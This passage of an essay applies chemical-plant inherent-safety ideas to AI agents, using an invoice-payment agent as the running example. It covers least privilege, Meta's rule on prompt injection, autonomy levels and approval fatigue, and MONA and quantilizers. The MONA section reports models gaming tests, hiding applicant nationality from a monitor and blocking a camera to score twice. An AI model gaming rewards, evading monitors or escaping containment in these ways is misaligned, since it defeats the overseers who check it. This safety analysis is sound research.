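LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, acknowledges that its argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of it. The last exclusion is important because such an agent would be easy to build. Somebody could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve a goal and have a program carry out each answer. LawZero would put any actions in separate code that people can inspect, with a filter to block dangerous answers. It also says that extending the predictor to agents is a current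 direction of its research, which gives some support to Gwern's argument.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The first use would be as a guardrail that estimates whether another company's AI is about to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This may be very useful, but it leaves the general agent in place and adds an active safeguard, like the switch that stops a mower's blade. Scientist AI is a substitute only when it does a job that an agent would otherwise have done, such as suggesting which experiment to run.

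### When the one skill is the hazard

Suppose a drug company trains a model to predict how poisonous a molecule will be, so that its chemists can drop dangerous candidates early. The model cannot write an email, run code or plan anything, but anyone who selects the molecules with the highest scores instead of the lowest will get a list of likely poisons.

Making the model narrower would not help, because narrowing can remove many harmful actions and still leave the worst one. If a general model could help with a hundred kinds of harm, the most serious of which involved poisons, removing the other ninety-nine would leave the worst case unchanged.

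The specialist could even be worse. It may predict toxicity more accurately than a general model, which would increase the maximum possible harm from that hazard. It also receives only a molecule's structure, so it cannot recognize a suspicious request, whereas a developer can train a general chatbot to refuse one. Replacing the chatbot with the specialist might then be a regrettable substitution, though it would be a large improvement for somebody who wanted only to prevent mistaken payments or stolen passwords.

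Drug designers need toxicity predictions, so the company can't remove them entirely, but it may be able to show less detail. If designers only need to know whether a molecule passes a safety limit, the software can answer yes or no without showing the score, so users can no longer rank the poisons. This limits what ordinary users can get, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies the model's parameters from reading the scores directly.

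Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could also restrict a narrow agent's actions to its own field, such as operating the robotic equipment in a drug laboratory. This limit is sensible for a self-driving car, but in a laboratory, access to the equipment may create the danger by letting the agent make molecules it could otherwise only list.

### Chains of narrow tools

A company could replace a general agent with separate narrow tools for reading emails, looking up suppliers, drafting replies and making payments. If these tools are connected, they can still do most of what the agent did, including paying a fraudster who sends a convincing email.

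Drexler acknowledged that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He thought engineers could deal with this more easily than with a single self-modifying agent, because they can inspect the components and avoid arrangements known to cause trouble, but he called for further study. Seven years later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues likewise left open whether their safety argument holds when several predictors interact.

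A good way to judge a chain of narrow tools is to check what chooses the next step. If a programmer has fixed the order in code, there are only one or a few sequences to check. If a general model chooses, ten tools allow 100,000 (10⁵) sequences of five steps, and nobody can review them all. A system run by a general model in this way is a general agent, however narrow its tools. It can do anything its tools can do, and the model can combine them in ways their designers never considered.

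Even a fixed chain can start to behave as if it had a goal when its results feed back into it. If the company automatically adjusted its email tool each week to favour whatever wording gets suppliers to accept late payment, the chain might be good at misleading suppliers after a year, even though no component plans anything. Turning off the automatic adjustment would stop this while leaving every tool in place.

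A person can also connect narrow tools into an agent. A clerk who copies each tool's output into the next without reading it gives a question-answering system a way to act. The company may believe the clerk is overseeing the tools, when in practice the clerk and the tools together work as a slow agent.

### Does the substitute do the same job?

The two acrylate processes were easy to compare because they made the same ester. A company replacing its invoice agent has to look more closely at what the agent did. Suppose the agent could log in to the bank, and the company replaces it with a task-specific model that reads invoices and a checked program that makes the payments. The hazard is a payment to a fraudster.

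The new system can probably handle ordinary invoices, but perhaps 15 of the 300 that arrive each day are unusual because they involve, for example, a disputed charge or a refund spread over several orders. The company can remove the agent if a clerk deals with those. If it instead keeps the agent for them, with the same access to the bank, a fraudster can still reach the agent by sending an unusual invoice.

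Whether the hazard shrinks depends on how the program works. One version reads the account number from the invoice and refuses to pay unless the number is on an approved list. That check is a safeguard that a bug could disable. Another version reads only the supplier's name and takes the account number from the company's own records. It doesn't need the check because it has no way to pay an account that isn't in those records. A question-answering system would also remove the model's power to pay, but a capable model could still mislead the clerk who makes the payments.

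With every safeguard off, the second version can still overpay a genuine supplier, and a bad enough bug could empty the account, as Knight Capital's losses suggest. The substitution reduces the worst case for fraud much more than the worst case for accidents, although a company has a better chance of recovering money from a supplier than from a thief.

The substitutes also differ in how easily somebody can undo them. Turning the payment program back into an agent would mean writing a new program around a general model, and the invoice reader would need retraining before it could do anything else. A question-answering system is much easier to convert, since Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent as soon as a programmer changes "display" to "carry out". Scientist AI has the same weakness if outsiders can run it in a loop.

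Substitution can move a hazard elsewhere. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they were stable, but that stability also let them reach the ozone layer. The payment program is hard to trick because it doesn't interpret what people write. For the same reason, it won't respond if a supplier emails to say that hackers broke into the supplier's system and the last three invoices are false. A general agent might read the email and hold the payments. The company therefore needs to send such messages to a clerk who has time to read them.

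## Moderate: restricting what an agent may touch and decide

Some work, such as resolving disputed charges that a fixed payment program can't handle, will still need a general agent. Its owner can keep the agent but limit the harm it can do. In a chemical plant, moderating means handling the same hazardous substance in a less dangerous state. For an agent, people usually propose restricting what it can reach, which kinds of access it has at the same time, and what it decides without a person.

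### Dilution or a fence

In Hendershot's ammonia example, a plant cut the reach of a hazardous cloud by up to a factor of ten by switching to a 28% solution in water. The plant didn't necessarily hold less ammonia, and its operators had to handle about 3.6 tonnes of solution (1/0.28) to deliver a tonne of it. The reach fell because water slows the ammonia's escape into the air, which requires no sensor, valve or operator. Alfred Nobel moderated nitroglycerine in 1867 by absorbing it in an inert solid to make dynamite, which was safer to carry and still broke rock.

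Under the heading "Moderate", AIChE's *Inherently Safer Design Alternatives* (2019) lists aqueous ammonia, which is ammonia diluted with water. It also lists dikes, the walls around a tank that hold in a spill. A dike doesn't change the liquid, and if it cracks, the spill spreads much as it would have without one. Process engineers therefore use "moderate" both for weakening a substance and for containing it, although the checklist labels dikes as passive designs.

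Another item on the checklist concerns material that becomes unstable when hot. Designers can heat the vessel with hot water at atmospheric pressure, which cannot get much above 100°C. A stronger heater with a thermostat set to 100°C would normally keep the vessel at the same temperature, but the vessel could overheat if the thermostat stuck.

Restrictions on agents divide in the same way. Access can be absent, as with the invoice agent that never received the bank account password, or it can exist but a rule can refuse it when the agent tries to act. Absent access lowers the worst-case ceiling because it puts harmful actions out of the agent's reach, while refusal is a safeguard that leaves the ceiling unchanged. The two look the same in ordinary operation because no money leaves the account in either case.

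### Which resources the agent can reach

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege in computer security before Kletz gave his Widnes lecture. They wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which resembles Kletz's reason for keeping inventories small.

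The software security nonprofit OWASP has applied the idea to language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. An invoice agent would have excessive functionality if its email tool could delete messages as well as read them, excessive permissions if its login could alter supplier records that it only needs to look up, and excessive autonomy if it could pay large sums without asking anyone. OWASP gives the same diagnosis whether the model made a mistake or an outsider manipulated it, just as Kletz's lesson from Flixborough did not depend on why the pipe broke.

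In December 2025 OWASP added a list of ten risks specific to agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes the misuse of legitimate tools, the abuse of identities and privileges, and polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the guidance also introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task.

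Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A programmer can read a payroll program and list the files it opens, but what an agent needs depends on what it decides to do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that most authorization systems grant fixed permissions in advance, while agents may need permissions that change with the task. It recommends permissions that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. It also advises people not to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, though this limit does little when the person has broad authority, as a finance director does.

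A list of resources can also be too coarse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The agent's permissions may cover the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI would tie the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for any new commitment. This is sensible, but it works by refusing a payment that the agent still has the means to make.

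OpenAI also proposes measures of what an agent could do, including the maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Suppose an invoice agent can log in to an account holding £400,000, and a rule sends anything beyond £5,000 a day to a clerk. The maximum completed effect is £5,000 a day, but the worst-case ceiling is £400,000 because it is calculated as if the rule had failed. If the company instead gives the agent its own account holding £20,000, the ceiling falls to £20,000. OpenAI's measure is useful to a security team deciding which agent to deal with first, but quoting it as the worst case for the £400,000 account would understate the possible loss by £395,000.

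Least privilege covers both blocking a way in and not providing one. *Safe Design Principles*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a locked cockpit door, where the lock keeps passengers out. If passengers could enter the cockpit only from outside the aircraft, they would have no way in during the flight.

### Which kinds of access it holds together

Two permissions can each be fairly harmless and do serious damage together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. Meta calls this an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such text, it advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

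- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the whole inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so a stranger's message could make it forward private emails. If any one is missing, the theft cannot be completed, just as a fire cannot start without fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. Meta says that an agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or an equally reliable check.

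The three ways of complying affect the worst case differently. Meta's hypothetical research assistant browses the web in an isolated browser with no saved logins, so it has no access to private accounts and its worst case is less severe. Meta's travel assistant keeps the customer's private information and its booking tools but asks for confirmation before each booking, which is a safeguard. Its internal coding agent can change a company's live systems but reads only material from trusted authors. That makes it much less likely that an outsider will misdirect the agent, but the worst case is unchanged because a plain mistake can still do everything the agent's access allows.

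Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

The invoice agent has all three properties if it reads suppliers' emails, sees the accounts and makes payments. The company could divide the work between two models. The first would read each invoice and pass on only a supplier number and an amount. The second would have access to the accounts but never see the supplier's words. This separation works only if the message between them contains nothing else. If the first model can add a free-text note, untrustworthy input reaches the second. IMDA recommends fixed message formats between agents for this reason.

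### Which decisions it makes alone

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. For example, an agent that may read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything, has more autonomy and a smaller action-space than one that can edit files and browse the web but needs a person's approval at every step.

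*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the model's capability, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | Person's role | What the agent does | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the person plans and decides | A clerk handles each invoice and asks the agent to find the matching order |
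| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the person, who can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide up the day's invoices |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the person's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks the clerk whether a supplier usually bills in advance |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except in risky or specified cases | The agent asks the clerk only about payments over £5,000 |
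| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the person can watch and stop it | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can read the log or switch it off |

IMDA draws on this scheme but condenses it to four levels. A company can use different levels for different tasks. Dayos, a business software company that IMDA describes, scored each type of IT support request by how bad an error would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

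A lower level of autonomy reduces the worst-case harm only if the person, not the agent, holds the access. In one level 1 system, only the clerk can log in to the bank, so the agent cannot pay anybody. In another, the agent has the login, and a screen asks the clerk to press "approve". The clerk's role is the same in both systems, but in the second the agent could empty the account if the approval step failed.

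### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should not build agents with full autonomy. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model that has no influence over what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They considered values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They accept that agents which leave people some control can be worth building.

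One reply is that this scale combines what a model can reach with what it can decide. A model that can write and run any code on an isolated computer holding nothing of value makes every decision but can do very little damage. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that isolation is itself a limit, so such a model is not fully autonomous. The disagreement is then partly about what "fully autonomous" means and partly about whether the limits are good enough.

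A more practical reply is that people cannot supervise everything. IMDA accepts that continuously overseeing all agents' work becomes impractical at scale, and recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as payments and permanent deletions. Approval also does little good if the person doesn't read the request, and there is now some evidence about how often that happens.

### Approval fatigue

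People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which then asked users to approve each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but stepping in doesn't help after an agent has made an irrevocable payment.

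The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest. Anthropic had a model make these judgements from limited context, so they are rough estimates.

A person may be involved without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most requests are probably for harmless commands and deserve approval.

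Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its product. But even people who refused three times as often would have approved about three in five of the dangerous commands.

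An automated check replaced most approvals. The check is a model that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through, so the human reviewers would have added about half a percentage point.

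The check does less well on some harder cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

These results weaken any argument for autonomy limits that relies on frequent approval requests, but they do not refute Mitchell and colleagues, because people seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, a person who had to approve only the irreversible ones would review four a day. IMDA also suggests recording how often reviewers overrule the agent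 and how quickly they answer, since very fast answers and very few refusals may mean that reviewers are not reading the requests.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check is better than constantly asking for approval, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

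### Absent and refused access in one system

A payroll agent that IMDA describes has both kinds of restriction. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses it to prepare and pay monthly salaries. Identity numbers, salary figures and bank details stay inside a protected hardware environment. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problem, so it cannot reveal a salary from its own context.

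A different safeguard protects the money. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at the base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the authorized limits. This refusal is much stronger than an instruction to the model because it doesn't depend on whether the model follows it. But it is still a refusal, and if the check failed, the agent could request a larger transfer.

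IMDA prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over prompts that tell it not to. It also prefers fixed rules over checks by another model wherever the rule can be written down. OpenAI similarly advises never relying on advisory checks alone to prevent something that must not happen. This is good advice about safeguards, and most companies will need it because they can't remove every dangerous kind of access.

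It is not always easy to distinguish an ability the agent lacks from one it is refused. An agent with a read-only login to the supplier database cannot change a record only because a database rule rejects its changes, whereas an agent that works from last night's copy has no connection to the original. Almost every software permission is a rule somewhere, so the practical test is how much would have to fail, or how much somebody would have to build, before the agent could act.

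Even when an agent has no access to a system, that restriction belongs to its surroundings, and the model itself keeps all its ability. Dilution changes the substance, so ammonia solution stays dilute when a truck carries it to another site. If the company connects the same model to another system, the model has its full ability there. All these restrictions depend on containment holding, and Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests.

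### A restricted invoice agent

Suppose the company keeps its agent for the 15 unusual invoices that arrive each day. It gives the agent an account holding £20,000 and a nightly copy of the supplier records, and has a clerk approve every payment over £1,000. Without these limits, the same agent would have the £400,000 account, the live records and no clerk approving its payments.

The main hazard is a wrong or fraudulent payment, which the company can measure in pounds. Theft of the supplier records and damage to them are separate hazards. The agent has the same skills in both designs, so the comparison does not measure the harm it could do with them elsewhere.

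The smaller account and the copied records reduce the first two hazards. The clerk's approval is a barrier, but it may be weak if the requests become routine. It would be stronger if the clerk had the only login and made the larger payments personally.

With every safeguard off, the agent can lose at most £20,000 instead of £400,000, and it cannot damage the original records. It can still leak the copy if it can send email, so the worst possible data theft is unchanged. To reduce that risk, the company would have to leave sensitive details out of the copy or take away the agent's means of sending them.

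An administrator can undo these restrictions in a few minutes by moving money or issuing a new login, whereas a plant built for ammonia solution would need a pressure vessel or a refrigerated tank before it could store pure ammonia as a liquid. Users of agents often remove restrictions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A company deploying an agent can reserve such changes for a few administrators, but it then relies on people following a procedure, with the usual weaknesses.

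Whoever refills the account takes on part of the hazard. An administrator who tops it up whenever it runs low, without checking where the last £20,000 went, has the same problem as a clerk who approves every request. If the limits delay too many genuine payments, staff may turn to tools the company doesn't control. OpenAI warns that this can happen when controls make legitimate work difficult.

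## Moderate: lowering speed, time horizon and optimization strength

An agent with limited access can still act quickly, plan far ahead and search hard for the action that scores highest. Its speed, time horizon and optimization strength are the nearest counterparts to temperature and pressure in a chemical plant. Hendershot gives figures for monomethylamine, a toxic gas that plants store as a liquid. A release from storage at 10°C can carry a dangerous concentration 1.9 km, but at −6°C the distance is only 0.6 km. But the tank stays cold only while the refrigeration runs, and Union Carbide had shut down its refrigeration unit at Bhopal. Similarly, an agent's speed is usually a setting that somebody can turn back up.

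### A pump that cannot go too fast

For a more permanent limit, AIChE's checklist suggests choosing a pump whose maximum capacity is below the safe rate of addition. Suppose a reactor's cooling system can carry away the heat from 40 litres of reactant a minute. A pump that delivers at most 30 litres a minute cannot overload it, whatever the operator or the control software does. A 100-litre pump with its controller set to 30 normally delivers the same flow, but it can overheat the reactor if the controller fails or somebody types 90 by mistake. Where liquid flows in by gravity, a narrow pipe or fixed opening has the same effect as the small pump.

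The small pump limits how fast material is fed but not how much. If the reaction stalls and nobody notices, unreacted material builds up and may later react all at once. Hendershot describes limiting the total with a feed tank that holds exactly enough for one batch and overflows back to storage. An operator would have to fill and empty the tank many times to cause a runaway. The tank makes a runaway much less likely but no less severe, and Hendershot calls it "more controversial" to count such a change as inherently safer.

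### What slowing an agent achieves

A slower agent does less harm before somebody stops it. If it makes r wrong payments a minute, each costing h pounds, and a clerk takes T minutes to notice and stop it, the company loses about rTh. If each wrong payment costs £200 and the clerk takes five minutes, the company loses £60,000 at 60 payments a minute and £1,000 at one payment a minute. Knight Capital's faulty software lost at least $6.7 million a minute, so its staff had very little time to work out what was wrong.

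The benefit depends on somebody watching. If the slow agent goes wrong just after the clerk leaves at 5 p.m., it can make 960 payments by 9 a.m. and lose £192,000. The company could run it only in office hours, or hold each payment in a queue where the clerk can cancel it. A lower speed also doesn't reduce the harm from a single disastrous action, such as one payment of £192,000. Some jobs also need speed. An agent that defends a network against a fast attacker may do more harm by waiting than by making a mistake.

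Speed matters for a robot that works beside people because a moving arm's kinetic energy, ½mv², rises with the square of its speed. If the moving parts weigh 20 kg, an arm travelling at 1 metre a second carries 10 joules. At 250 millimetres a second, a common limit while a person is programming an industrial robot at close range, it carries about 0.6 joules. Designers also have to limit force, because a slow arm can still crush a hand against a table. A weak motor limits force inherently, as a small pump limits flow, whereas a strong motor that stops when a sensor detects contact relies on an active safeguard. However, a weak motor cannot lift heavy parts.

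### Waymo's freeway ban

California recently restricted the conditions in which a large AI system may operate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

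The regulators objected to how the cars responded to closures and police, not to speed as such, but speed affects how much harm such a mistake can do. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the energy of the same car at 25, and it travels farther before anyone can react. However, the ban moves some trips from freeways to city streets, which have their own hazards, including more pedestrians and cyclists.

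Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that over 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current version is. Neither point establishes how severe a freeway crash could be.

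The ban also leaves the cars mechanically able to drive at freeway speed. Waymo had previously paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, then made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. Using a motor too weak for freeways would be closer to the small pump, but would require a different car.

### Training a model one step at a time

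Slowing an agent does not change which actions it chooses. For example, a chess program limited to one move a day plays at least as well as before. A developer can change the agent's choices by limiting how far ahead it learns to plan during training.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless setting up a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method for preventing these multi-step hacks, which they called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At the first of T steps, the two kinds of training favour the action that maximizes

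ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA: r₁ + v₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and v₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. (Ordinary training may also discount distant rewards.) The overseer, which can be a person or another model, must predict this usefulness without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long tasks, because the overseer can reward a sensible first step. But the agent gains nothing from a first step that is useful only as part of a plan the overseer does not understand.

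Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write valid tests that all had the same correct answer. If the task is to recognize prime numbers and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" passes. This model's measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

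In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but raised doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the nationality made the model's decisions much worse. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

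The third, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid game in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original project's published results for one version of the game, and found that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

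That agent had a perfect overseer, but Heath also tried overseers that had learned to judge actions from examples. None of the agents trained with these overseers cheated noticeably, but the best of them did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little. When an agent rarely does anything useful, the absence of noticeable cheating is weak evidence that a safety method works.

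Farquhar and colleagues found that the danger returned when approval depended on results. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of a model complete the decision and used its score as the overseer's estimate. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. In the grid game, they found that longer planning horizons made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

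MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to known tests. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, which becomes harder as models become more capable. The method also gives up good plans that people cannot foresee. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder at first, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought existing systems did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first. Agents have since become much more capable, which strengthens the case for trying MONA.

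A MONA model may still plan several steps ahead, because it can learn planning from pretraining text. The method removes a reason to learn harmful plans but does not remove the ability to make them.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best

Optimization strength is how hard a system searches for the action that scores highest on its objective. Searching hard is dangerous when the objective leaves something out. If a company scores an agent on how much it saves on suppliers' bills, the highest-scoring plan might be to invent reasons not to pay them.

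*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an alternative called the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised there. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a competent clerk might do, weighted by how often clerks do them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

The limit on its harm follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted distribution picks action a. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the total probability and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. It therefore picks any action with probability

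Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm from action a, and no harm is negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a clerk would do something disastrous 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 100 times as often, or 1% of the time.

The bound is exact if, for example, the company has 10,000 equally likely plans for cutting its bills and the only fraudulent one has the highest score. An ordinary optimizer always picks that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses fraud 1% of the time and an honest, money-saving plan 99% of the time. With q = 0.0001, it would keep only the top plan and always choose fraud, so the guarantee would be worthless.

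A quantilizer's protection comes from spreading its choices across actions. *When to use quantilization* explains why subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score, which looks simpler, doesn't work as well. A system with such a penalty tends to settle on one action, and if that action has a hidden flaw, the system chooses it every time.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound covers only one decision. If the agent makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that computing the safer policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The extended method still needs a trusted distribution whose expected harm is limited.

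That requirement is strong. A clerk's ordinary actions are safe partly because of their surroundings, such as a manager who would query an odd payment, and they may not be safe for an agent working elsewhere. Any harm must also show up in the average outcome of the trusted actions. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the hidden effects of an action can be very bad but only moderately good. If the effects can also be arbitrarily good, a few hugely beneficial actions can hide a few disastrous ones in the average. The quantilizer might then keep the disastrous actions and discard the beneficial ones, so only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

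Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward earned points for leaning forward. Ordinary optimizers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the hopping robot fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Carey's theory and the one where the theory predicted the most benefit. Errors in learning the trusted distribution from recorded play may explain the shortfall.

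### When more optimization makes the results worse

Larger experiments on optimization strength use language models, which developers often train to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used one reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, trained another to imitate it, and optimized answers to score well with the imitation. The first model's score rose and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept improving.

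They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The same measure applies to a quantilizer. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so K = ln(1/q), or about 4.6 when q = 0.01. With d = √K, Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning is

true score gained = d(α − β ln d)

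where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak comes at about d = 7.4, and by d = 20 the model is no better than when it started.

The problem also occurs when training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the last.

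Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. A model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the human judges, and much smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons between answers. With n comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

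√min(ln n, K)

Raising K beyond about ln n therefore adds nothing and may make the answers worse. More data helps very slowly. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons, because ln n has to quadruple.

These results give developers a selfish reason to moderate optimization, because going past the peak reduces quality as well as safety. Nypro's operators had a similar reason for keeping conversion low at Flixborough. But the experiments measured the average quality of answers, not the worst harm an answer could do. The optimization level with the best average may still be too high for an agent that can make large payments.

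### Can a setting be inherent?

Suppose the company slows its invoice agent to one payment a minute by editing a settings file. The hazard is again a wrong or fraudulent payment. The agent now loses less money per minute to such payments, so the change reduces the hazard itself rather than adding a barrier against it.

With every safeguard off, though, nobody stops the agent, and at £200 a payment it empties the £400,000 account in about 33 hours instead of 33 minutes. A speed limit reduces the worst-case harm only where speed itself causes the harm, as when a robot arm hits somebody. MONA does not reduce the worst case, because the harmful actions remain possible. Nor does a quantilizer, except that it never picks an action that the trusted distribution never picks. Software that could choose only from a fixed list of recorded actions would therefore rule out all others, but a model that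 has learned to imitate those actions does not guarantee this.
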